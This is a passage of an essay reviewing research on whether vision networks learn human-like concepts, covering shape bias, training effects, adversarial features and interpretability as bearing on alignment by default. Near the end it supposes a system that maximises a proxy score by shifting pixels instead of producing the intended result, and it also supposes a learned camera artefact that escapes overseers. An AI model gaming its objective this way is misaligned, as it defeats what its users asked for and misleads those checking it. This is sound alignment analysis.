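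The same applies to the feature-importance maps from the ClickMe game, in which players studied clear pictures. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) found that the best network's maps agreed with people's maps only 38% as well as people's maps agreed with each other. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that more accurate networks still matched people less well after the maps were reduced to a sixteenth of their size. Fine speckle in the maps therefore doesn't explain the mismatch, although shrinking a map is a different test from blurring the picture.

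There is evidence that people take in some of the subtle patterns that mislead networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, altered photographs by at most 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255 so that networks would favour a particular category. They showed people two versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People picked the version altered towards that category slightly more often than chance. The same patterns can completely change a network's answer, so the main difference here is how much weight people and networks give them.

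A fuller test of the explanation would use networks that can move their gaze. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) reports that a vision-language model with a sharp centre and a blurred periphery developed human-like eye movements when it maximised its understanding of scenes. This suggests that machines with human visual limits will seek out similar evidence to people, but not yet that they will form similar concepts from it. *FoAViS* (2026) presents another model of this type and notes that most comparisons between network and human representations have used networks that process a picture in a single pass.

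### How far this supports optimism

This explanation is the most favorable to the hope that machines learn human concepts by default. Wolff and colleagues changed nothing inside OpenCLIP, so ordinary training had already produced whatever led to the more human mistakes. The result also fits the theory of natural latents, whose guarantee covers only observers that agree on observables. A person who sees a brief, blurred image and a network that receives every pixel don't meet that condition, so their disagreement is weak evidence against shared concepts.

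If differences in information explained the whole divergence between people and machines, credence in human-compatibility would fall only from 70% to 67%, as in the first row of the earlier table of invented numbers. They explain much of the gap on briefly flashed pictures but little of the gap in similarity judgments, so credence should fall further.

The main objection is that a deployed system keeps its full input. On sharp pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, OpenCLIP followed the texture in 40% of the cases where it chose one of the two. In those cases, a human-like way of classifying the picture was available, but the model didn't use it. Suppose people train a system on examples of safe and unsafe machinery, and the unsafe examples share a faint pattern from one type of camera. The system could learn the pattern as part of "unsafe", and the people checking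 its answers would never see why it was wrong about a new machine.

Developers could also run such a system on blurred copies and examine the cases where its answer changes. This would reveal some decisions that depend on detail people can't see, but it would also flag many where that detail is useful, like the markings on the jellyfish. Permanently blurring the input would reduce accuracy, as it did for OpenCLIP. Wolff and colleagues suspect that the conflict is fundamental, because a machine can only recognise more than people can by using features that people don't.

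Training can make a network rely less on detail that it still receives. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that imitated the eyesight of a newborn and gradually improved to that of a 25-year-old, then tested them on sharp pictures. Shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.85. Imitating only the development of sharpness gave 0.41, while imitating only that of contrast sensitivity gave 0.73, apparently because the strongest patterns carry an object's outline and the faint ones carry its texture. A milder version reached 0.70 and was more accurate than the standard network, at 65% compared with 63%. So a system can have its full input and still rely mostly on what people can see. But in these experiments that took a curriculum designed to imitate human development, and alignment by default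 assumes that no such special method is needed.

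## Explanation two: the machines share their training

Experiments that imitated a child's developing eyesight during training changed how networks see, which suggests that vision networks usually see as they do because of how they are usually trained. Most learn from photographs that people took and posted on the web. Engineers train them to name objects from lists of human nouns, match pictures with captions, or recognise that two crops come from the same photograph. Nearly all are convolutional networks or transformers. People learn to see over years of moving about and handling things, with very few labels.

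On this view, networks agree with one another because their makers train them in similar ways, and they differ from people because people learn in other ways. Convergence among networks would then reflect the industry's training habits and be only weak evidence about the structure of the world.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it can't see red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it developed, so two systems represent things alike to the extent that their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and objective.

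According to the Umwelt hypothesis, a fully trained system can still differ from others because it solved a different problem. Bosch and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises dog breeds and another that finds tumours, which detect different features although neither is a worse model of the world. Under the rival view, universal convergence, more data and capacity should bring every system closer to one best representation, and whatever systems don't share is error.

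If universal convergence is right, differences between systems should be mostly random and should shrink as systems improve. The gap between people and networks doesn't look random, since many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Bosch and colleagues count this gap, along with the differences between species, as evidence for their view. It isn't conclusive, because immature systems could all rely on the same shortcut and stop as they improve.

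The evidence on whether agreement grows as networks improve is more of a problem for universal convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the three reasons Huh and colleagues gave for convergence explain why agreement might grow, not why it exists at all. But the study of 162 vision models found no reliable increase in agreement with accuracy. Shared training could explain a level of agreement that stays the same as networks improve.

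Defenders of convergence reply that similar representations recur in networks with different designs, data and objectives. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this overwhelming. Bosch and colleagues answer that the networks differ less than they seem. Researchers have mostly compared convolutional networks and transformers trained on pictures of human surroundings, and tested them on similar pictures. This would also explain why the dimensions that networks share look human-like.

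A weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that it can explain almost any agreement after the fact. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. They would explain such a case by overlapping constraints, perhaps at a deeper level than the obvious ones. So the hypothesis is testable only if researchers say beforehand which constraints matter and then vary them.

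The Umwelt hypothesis is also compatible with much of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Nearly every capable learner shares the constraint of having to predict distant things from limited information. If this constraint matters more than the others, different learners will still learn the concept "tree". The Umwelt hypothesis threatens human-compatibility only if the constraints that separate people from machines matter more than this shared one.

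### Networks trained by the same recipe

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared networks with one another and with two macaques. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two. Each picture's position along that direction measures how strongly the activity favours "car" over "plane". They then correlated two systems' positions for the same cars and corrected for noise. A high correlation means that the same cars are clear cases, or doubtful ones, for both systems. Unlike error consistency (κ), this measure isn't affected by a general preference for one answer.

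| Systems compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Ordinary ImageNet networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets and monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks and one another | 0.69 |

Ordinary networks from different families were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were, and networks from the same family were much more similar. The nine adversarially trained networks agreed closely with each other despite having different architectures, but agreed much less with ordinary networks. Adversarial training had moved them into a tighter cluster without bringing them any closer to the monkeys. We would expect this if the training recipe creates the cluster, and it is hard to reconcile with a single attractor for all networks. The figure for agreement between monkeys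 is a rough benchmark, though, because it comes from only two monkeys, with 100 recorded neurons in each.

Qian and colleagues also question the very high κ between networks in the 2020 study of error consistency. They found that combining the probabilities of related ImageNet labels, as that study did, strongly biased networks towards some answers on altered pictures. If several networks all default to "clock" on pictures that are hard to classify, they will all misclassify the hard pictures of everything else, even if they process the pictures quite differently.

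When Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each network instead, the high κ largely disappeared. On the monkey dataset, κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey, so a gap between networks and primates remained. A fitted classifier measures what a network's representation could support, and the original procedure still produced the favoured answers. But some of the best-known evidence for a machine attractor seems to come from a shared set of labels and rule for pooling them.

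Similar doubts have arisen about language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models had a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data. The two numbers alone don't establish this, because training could destroy the initial resemblance and build a different one that scores lower. They do show that a high CKA between trained models should be compared with an untrained baseline. Design also mattered in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), where three models of one general type had a higher CKA with each other than with a fourth of another type. Neighbour overlap did not separate the fourth model from the other three.

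### How many independent witnesses the models amount to

If networks share their training, counting them exaggerates the evidence. Suppose that n models each give a measurement with variance σ², and every pair of measurements has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent witnesses:

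m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 16 models and an assumed ρ of 0.7, m is 16/11.5, or about 1.4. This is an illustration, because nobody has measured the relevant ρ. The table gives other values:

| Assumed ρ | Witnesses from 16 models | Witnesses from 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however many models researchers add. Suppose one model's result would favour the convergence claim by two to one. Sixteen independent results of the same strength would together favour it by 65,536 to one, while the equivalent of 1.4 independent results would favour it by only about 2.6 to one.

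The relevant ρ measures only the agreement that shared training would produce whether or not the world has natural abstractions, so it would be a mistake to use the raw agreement between models. If sixteen bystanders give the same account of a car crash, their agreement is good evidence if they all saw it but poor evidence if they all read the same newspaper report. The 0.69 agreement between adversarially trained networks mixes the effects of the world and of shared training. To separate them, researchers have to change the training and see how much agreement remains. The much lower agreement between adversarially trained and ordinary networks suggests that a good part of the 0.69 came from the shared training method.

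Agreement among people is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a genome, a type of eye and a childhood among objects that other people made. Eight billion people may amount to only a few independent observers. A disagreement between machines and people is therefore closer to one observer disagreeing with another than to a large majority disagreeing with an exception. A network trained on very different pictures, or an animal with a very different eye, would provide more evidence than another thousand classifiers trained on web photographs.

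Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't establish what their shared features represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when someone sees a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't settle whether it represents dogs or a category that includes both dogs and badly lit horses. The same ambiguity arises in networks. If nearly all training photographs of boats include water, every network might form a feature for boats on water. Comparing the networks on similar photographs couldn't show whether they had learned that feature or the concept "boat", so researchers would need a different test, such as a photograph of a boat on a trailer.

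### Changing the objective and the images

The best evidence for this explanation comes from varying a network's training objective and its architecture separately, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) did with the odd-one-out task. ResNet-50 networks trained on different objectives differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. Among networks with the same objective but different architectures, agreement barely changed, although ImageNet accuracy varied a good deal. The number of parameters made no difference either. Across all models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10.

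The exact training objective mattered even among networks trained without labels. Some of these learn only to give two versions of one photograph similar representations. Others, called contrastive networks, also learn to give different photographs dissimilar representations. Two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, agreed with people better than three non-contrastive ones did, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet.

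Networks trained on captioned images or on very large labelled collections also did better than those trained on ImageNet alone. These networks often differ in size and method as well as in data, so this comparison isolates the effect of data less well. One result also goes against the simplest version of the explanation. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

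The training objective can also affect how much networks agree. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models and found that the objective strongly influences whether similarities between networks on one set of pictures carry over to another. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a small theoretical model, the objective determines which kinds of agreement recur reliably across independent runs.

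Brain recordings give a different ranking of causes. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 models while holding other factors constant. The training images had the largest effect on how well a model predicted brain activity, while architecture and objective had almost none. The apparent conflict over objectives may come from differences in measurement. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks' similarities directly, while linear prediction of brain activity can reweight a network's features, which can hide differences between objectives. The 224-model study also suggests that the standard methods may be too flexible.

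Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, controlled the images more tightly. DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images. They trained three 300-million-parameter copies from scratch on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs of the human world, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. They used each network's activations to predict brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four others, all of whom had looked at everyday scenes or objects.

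Training improved the predictions for all three networks, including the two trained without everyday photographs. The network trained on everyday photographs did best in every brain region studied, from the first visual area to the prefrontal cortex. Its layers also matched the brain's order of processing most closely, both across the cortex and over time.

This result partly supports both sides. Satellite and cell images have enough in common with everyday scenes that training on them moves a network part of the way towards human vision, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect. Raugel and colleagues think that mainly low-level structure carries over, which is not yet a concept such as "tree". Training on pictures of the human world produced the rest of the improvement. But the people in the scanner were also looking at pictures of the human world, so the photograph-trained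 network may have had an advantage only because the test resembled its training. Raugel and colleagues suggest testing this by recording people's responses to other kinds of image.

Network size and length of training also had effects. In a separate set of networks trained on 1.7 billion photographs, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion, a small gain for a fiftyfold increase in size. The gain was concentrated in higher regions, which also took much longer to match during training than early visual areas did. So scale can matter, even though Muttenthaler and colleagues found no effect on similarity judgments.

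Raugel and colleagues compared their networks with brains but not with one another. Comparing how the three copies organise everyday photographs would be very informative. If the satellite and cell networks organised them much as the ordinary one did, shared training images could not be the main cause of machine agreement. All three also share an architecture and an objective, so a full test would have to vary those as well.

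### Training on what people notice

If training causes the gap between networks and people, different training should close it. Fel and colleagues tried this with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It uses the human maps from the ClickMe game, which cover nearly 200,000 pictures, and compares them with the network's own maps during training. Training then minimises

classification error + λ Σᵢ ‖network map − human map‖ᵢ,

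where i runs over several levels of blur, λ sets how much the maps count, and a standard penalty on large weights is left out. The comparison uses only the regions that matter most in each map.

Half of the 84 networks tested matched people no better than a single average map, the same for every picture, that mostly marked the centre. After harmonization, a vision transformer's agreement with human maps rose from 29% to 73% of the agreement between people, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about four points. Two of the other three networks harmonized, VGG16 and ResNet-50, showed similar gains. A network can therefore become more accurate without its vision becoming less human-like.

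A network that learns to reproduce human maps could be copying the maps without seeing any more like a person. Fel and colleagues checked this with 199 people, who had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. They measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in a more human way than the ordinary one's, though its training had included no such task. Linsley (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that harmonized networks also better predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. Since maps made from people's clicks improved the match to another species' brain, they probably capture something more general than the habits of people playing a game.

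In ClickMe, a network had to recognise the object from the regions players marked, so players may have learned to mark what worked for a machine. But harmonized networks also did better on 200 pictures from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which both players were people.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that networks can learn human-like strategies but that further gains "will not come for free from internet data". They would prefer to find training that resembles a primate's experience, with moving scenes and surroundings to interact with, so that networks can learn these strategies without being given human answers.

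### Training on what people judge similar

Networks can also learn from human judgments of similarity. In a 2025 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues stretched and rotated a large vision model's representation to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three images. The resulting model, the teacher, predicted new choices 61.7% of the time, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They used the teacher to label a much larger set of image trios from ImageNet, so a limited number of human answers produced as much training material as they needed. They then trained other networks to reproduce those labels.

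The retrained networks agreed with people far more often about broad categories, and they became uncertain about the trios on which people were slow to answer. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5 from between −0.01 and 0.18, although the training included no response times. The networks also became more like one another, as expected of networks with the same teacher.

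Retraining also helped the networks learn from examples. When each network was given one labelled picture per category, the retrained version did better than the original in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also did better on photographs that usually mislead networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This bears on the worry that a machine will take a few human examples to mean something people didn't intend. After retraining, the network that had grouped lizards with plants placed them near other animals, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of "animal".

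*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that the trios in the standard collection of such judgments are randomly chosen objects. Three random objects usually differ in broad category, so the judgments contain little information about finer distinctions.

A model that resembles people in one respect may also not resemble them in another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found that the models whose learning most resembled people's tended to match ClickMe maps less well, with a correlation of −0.48. This result compares existing models, so it doesn't show that training for one kind of resemblance harms the other. But developers who want a human-like system may have to decide which human traits they need.

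### Whether the human concepts were already there

These interventions might have given the networks new concepts, or only changed the weight of concepts they already had. The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, who left each network unchanged and fitted a single matrix that stretched and rotated its representation to match people's choices. They then tested the result on objects left out of the fitting. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the human ceiling of 67%. Because a single linear adjustment achieved this, most of the information behind people's choices must already have been present in an accessible form.

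The concepts of food and animals were recovered well, but those of sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were not, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet. This pattern fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, because animals differ from other things in many ways that any observer could detect, while crowns and thrones are alike mostly because of human custom. The pattern also fits the shared-training explanation, because a network can learn custom only from data that record it. Networks trained on captions or very large collections did much better on the sports objects.

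More data of the same kind may not close the gap with humans. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet the networks trained on them all scored within about a point and a half of one another. Adding a language model has not been enough so far either. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision networks but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

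### By default or by effort

If shared training explains the divergence, machine agreement is weak evidence in either direction. Machines would probably have diverged from people whether or not human concepts are natural, so the divergence should barely lower anyone's confidence in human-compatibility. The same explanation also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, because a network that learns "food" from photographs people took of their dinners has not discovered the concept independently. Anyone whose confidence rested partly on finding human concepts in such networks should have been less confident to begin with.

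The outlook for alignment is more hopeful in one way, since training can make models more human-like, sometimes while also making them more accurate. But both successful methods used human answers that researchers had collected for the purpose, so the alignment took deliberate effort. That effort was modest for object recognition, where people mostly agree and can answer in seconds. Human values are harder, because people disagree about them and their ratings are an imperfect proxy for what they want. Success at object recognition gives little reason to think that problem is solved.

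Alignment by default could still succeed if ordinary training data already reflect human concepts, and to a considerable extent they do. People choose what to photograph and write the captions, and a system that learns to predict their words has to learn many of the distinctions they make. The fitted matrix suggests that ordinary training supplies most of the concepts and deliberate training corrects their relative weight.

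Machines could learn human concepts this way even if those concepts aren't natural abstractions, but only by training on human data. A system that learned mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or its own trial and error would be less likely to keep distinctions that matter only to people. It should still arrive at many human concepts if they are natural, but it may not if machines have been getting them from the captions.

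## Explanation three: machines use structure that people cannot

The first two explanations attribute the gap between people and networks to things researchers could change, such as the sharpness of the pictures or the method of training. The third, which would be harder to act on, is that photographs may contain real regularities that help identify what they show but that people don't perceive. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to discourage a network from using these regularities, and a stronger network can find more of them. On this view, networks agree with one another because they have found the same regularities, and human vision is the outlier because it misses them.

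Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks use strategies that a biological visual system would struggle to use. They cite an older experiment by Ullman and colleagues, in which removing a few pixels could suddenly make a picture unrecognisable to people. Early networks showed no such sudden failure, perhaps because they were also using other information in the picture. The experiment was small, and it doesn't identify what that other information might be.

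### Faint patterns that predict the answer

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change something that predicts the right answer. Researchers had often treated such failures as quirks of the networks.

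Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f(x) be any number that a network could compute from a picture x. Simplifying their definitions slightly, a feature is useful if it tends to point to the right answer:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second.

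Suppose every photograph of a dog carries a faint pattern that raises half the pixels by one brightness level out of 255 and lowers the other half by one, and every photograph of a cat carries the reverse. The rest of the picture varies by about 20 levels from pixel to pixel, so people can't see the pattern. A network can detect it by adding the pixels the pattern raises, subtracting the others and taking the average. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has about 50,000 pixels, so the score is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with noise of only 20/√50,000, or about 0.09. The network can therefore tell dogs from cats almost perfectly. Reversing the pattern in a photograph of a dog changes each pixel by only two levels. The network would then classify the photograph as a cat, but people would still see the same dog.

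Two networks that learned separately from such photographs would probably both rely on the pattern, because it predicts the label better than ears or tails do. Both would fail on the same altered pictures, while people would not. Their reliance on the pattern would explain both why the networks converge with each other and why they diverge from people.

The divergence could also grow as machines become more capable. If the pattern were ten times fainter, a network that estimated it by averaging 1,000 labelled photographs would correctly classify about 57% of new ones from the pattern alone, rising to about 86% if it averaged a million.

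To show that real photographs contain useful features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly so that an ordinary network mistook them for another category. They then gave each picture the label of that category, so a picture that looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

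| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong category for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A little of the accuracy in the second row could come from visible features, because the alterations might have changed those slightly too. In the third row, every picture labelled "cat" might look like a dog, so a network that learned from what people see would do worse than guessing. The networks must therefore have learned from the faint alterations.

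### Whether all machines find the same patterns

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this is hard to explain if each network just has its own bugs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, which suggests that they and the ResNet-50 use similar features.

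Other adversarial examples do seem to be bugs. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs alterations that fool a network without reflecting any regularity in the photographs. These alterations don't transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. So a network's sensitivity to invisible changes doesn't by itself show that it has found a real regularity.

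A stronger objection is that the shared patterns may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave non-robust features from networks that had learned from labels to networks that learn in three other ways: by matching two versions of a picture, by filling in hidden patches, or by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that each method achieved with ordinary pictures, while non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Adversarial examples made for one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another.

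This makes the patterns look like products of training on labels, which is closer to the second explanation than the third. The test isn't conclusive, because all the features came from networks trained on labels. Networks trained in other ways may find faint patterns of their own. But if each method finds different patterns, those patterns can't explain why networks trained by different methods agree.

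### Networks trained to ignore faint changes

Adversarial training is a more direct test. A network that has to withstand changes of four brightness levels per pixel can't rely on a pattern that changes each pixel by only one level, because an adversary could reverse it. If such patterns caused the gap between machines and people, adversarial training should close most of it.

The results on adversarial training are mixed. Linsley and colleagues compared several networks with human maps of important regions, and an adversarially trained network came closest. Adversarial training also made metamers easier for people to recognise. But Qian and colleagues found that it brought networks no closer to monkeys.

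The pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to split pairs of adversarially trained networks seem to give the most damaging result. To make each one, they assigned the two networks different answers, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator's output for pictures that minimised

−log P₁(lion | x) − log P₂(race car | x),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to their assigned answers. This is small only when both networks are confident. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the pictures contained object-like forms instead of noise. Ten people judged each picture, with no time limit.

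Even when all ten people chose the same label, each of the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. Here too, the design forces the average over networks to be close to 50%, so that average doesn't show that the networks were guessing. But no network scored far above 50%, which is better evidence that none of them shared people's category preferences. In a simulation where one did, it scored between 85% and 88%.

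The unanimous pictures do show that the disagreements weren't confined to ambiguous images. For each one, a network trained to ignore faint changes gave an answer that was clearly wrong by human standards. Faint patterns therefore can't be the whole cause of the gap, but they could be part of it, because the training only partly worked. The four networks classified 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 42% to 62% after a strong attack. Reznik and colleagues also didn't test ordinary networks on the same pictures, so we can't tell how much of the gap adversarial training closed.

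The 17 robust networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. So the networks had no shared way of judging these pictures that people lacked. But the search was designed to find pictures on which robust networks disagree, which probably lowered their agreement. Among the 17, the more robust networks didn't reliably agree more with people.

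In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied networks trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Stronger adversarial training made the networks' representations more similar, but their answers agreed less. The disagreement arose mainly in the last layer, which turns a representation into an answer, and retraining that layer made the answers more alike. This fits the finding by Qian and colleagues that new classifiers fitted to adversarially trained networks agreed closely.

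Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using faint patterns, made their representations more alike on ImageNet, and on two smaller datasets most measures showed no reliable trend. If faint patterns were the main thing ordinary networks had in common, the training should have made the representations less alike. Klabunde and colleagues also made pictures that, much like metamers, kept only the features a particular network used. The stronger the adversarial training, the more the networks agreed about each other's pictures. Ordinary networks therefore seem to use faint features that differ a good deal from one network to the next. Such features could explain some of the divergence from people, but they don't explain the convergence among machines well.

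Human vision also doesn't seem to be just a more limited version of machine vision. If networks used everything that people use and more, they should withstand every distortion at least as well as people do. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, some distortions hurt networks more than people and others hurt networks less, while human accuracy was steadier across the different kinds. People seem to rely on cues that survive more kinds of damage. People can also see some of the cues that set networks apart, such as watermarks and backgrounds, but don't treat them as part of the object.

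### Olah's curve

Even if today's networks differ from people mainly because they use poor shortcuts, stronger ones might differ because they use structure that people cannot. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, proposed a curve that describes how this could happen. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports it as a graph of interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's inner workings, against the model's strength.

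Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise. Olah expected this to continue until about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

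Olah confirmed the account in the comments under Hubinger's essay and said the last stage would be gradual, with alien concepts that were extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but took more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that the decline in interpretability was an artefact of relying on an unaided human observer, and that an observer with enough AI help might keep up. Such help could preserve interpretability as a safety method, but it wouldn't rescue the human-compatibility claim, because a concept that people can grasp only with a machine's help isn't one they already think with.

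There was little evidence for the rising part of the curve. Olah had found InceptionV1, a network from 2014, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected in a later review that a neuron can appear to represent a human concept without anyone knowing how the network computes it. A wide enough search for pictures that strongly activate such a neuron also finds bizarre images that don't resemble anything.

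Later experiments did not find that the rise continued. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about single units in nine networks. People saw pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every network. No newer network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

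People can choose correctly in that test without understanding the unit, by ruling out the wrong picture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, and people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. The paper therefore broke the activity of six vision transformers into features, showed people examples of each feature, and asked them to click where that feature would appear in a new picture.

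On an interpretability scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86, while four widely used general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability didn't track performance on any benchmark examined, so the six models tested are not evidence that it keeps rising or that it falls as models improve. The comparison may also favour the ImageNet network, because the test used ImageNet pictures and selected features that mattered for ImageNet's human-named categories.

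In this experiment, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they scored lowest at predicting where those features would appear. A researcher who recognises a human concept inside a network could therefore easily be mistaken.

### A passing phase or a permanent departure

A gap between machines and people today is consistent with two forecasts. One is a permanent departure, in which machines become more human-like for a while and then less so as they grow more capable, because they keep finding useful structure that people can't use. The other is a passing phase, in which the gap comes from immature learning and eventually closes as machines grow more capable.

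So far, the departure of networks from monkey recordings looks permanent, since their fit to the recordings rose with accuracy at first and then levelled off or declined. However, some frontier models match the human ceiling on silhouettes in Athreya's tests. But a silhouette has no surface texture or faint shading, so a model could match people there and still rely on structure in photographs that people cannot see.

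Human-likeness may not follow a single curve. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between how well 12 networks scored as models of the visual system and how well their texture representations matched categories that people use, such as "striped" or "bumpy". With so few networks, the study could have missed a moderate relation, but a rise or fall on one measure need not appear on another.

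The best argument that this is a passing phase is that many faint patterns hold only in narrow conditions. Suppose the dog pattern comes from one make of camera that supplied 1% of a large collection, while ears identify dogs with 95% accuracy whichever camera was used. A network that relied on the pattern alone would have to guess on the other 99% of photographs, so its accuracy would be 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 50%, or 50.5%. A network trained on the whole collection would do much better to learn about ears, though one trained only on that camera's photographs would learn to rely on the pattern.

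More varied experience should therefore push a learner towards features that hold widely, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But a very capable network could learn these features and also learn to recognise the camera and use the pattern whenever it applies. Some faint structure may also hold everywhere. If a slight change in tissue texture reliably reveals a disease, a better network will use it more, however much data it sees. Linsley and colleagues think that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may be valuable for analysing medical images. As networks become more capable, they could therefore stop differing from people because of accidents of the data but still differ because of human limits.

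Researchers could tell the forecasts apart by training networks of many sizes with one method on increasingly varied pictures, then comparing them with people on photographs with and without faint detail. If the departure is permanent, the strongest networks would differ more from people on the full photographs, and removing the detail would restore more of the agreement. If it is a passing phase, agreement on the full photographs would recover by itself.

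### What a permanent departure would cost

A permanent departure would do the most damage of the three explanations to the hope that capable systems learn human concepts by default. Blurring a test picture or collecting more data would not solve the problem, because the machine would have found something better for its task. For someone who takes human-compatibility to mean that machines think in human concepts, this case is close to the last row of the earlier table of invented numbers, where credence falls from 70% to 23%.

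Human concepts might still be computable from the machine's variables, as in the shape and texture example. In the dog photographs, half a picture is enough to reveal the faint pattern and, usually, the animal's shape. Both are therefore nearly redundant in the sense of the natural latents theorems, and a machine would have to keep both to account for everything the two halves share. But the theorems don't determine which one it would use to classify a new picture or choose an action.

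The difference matters most when a system pursues a goal. Suppose developers ask a system for photographs with more dogs in them, and it judges success by the faint pattern. It could get a perfect score by shifting each pixel by two levels, without adding any dogs. A feature is non-robust because it is easy to produce without the thing it normally indicates, and this also makes it a bad goal. The system might have an excellent concept of a dog and still not use it when deciding what to do.

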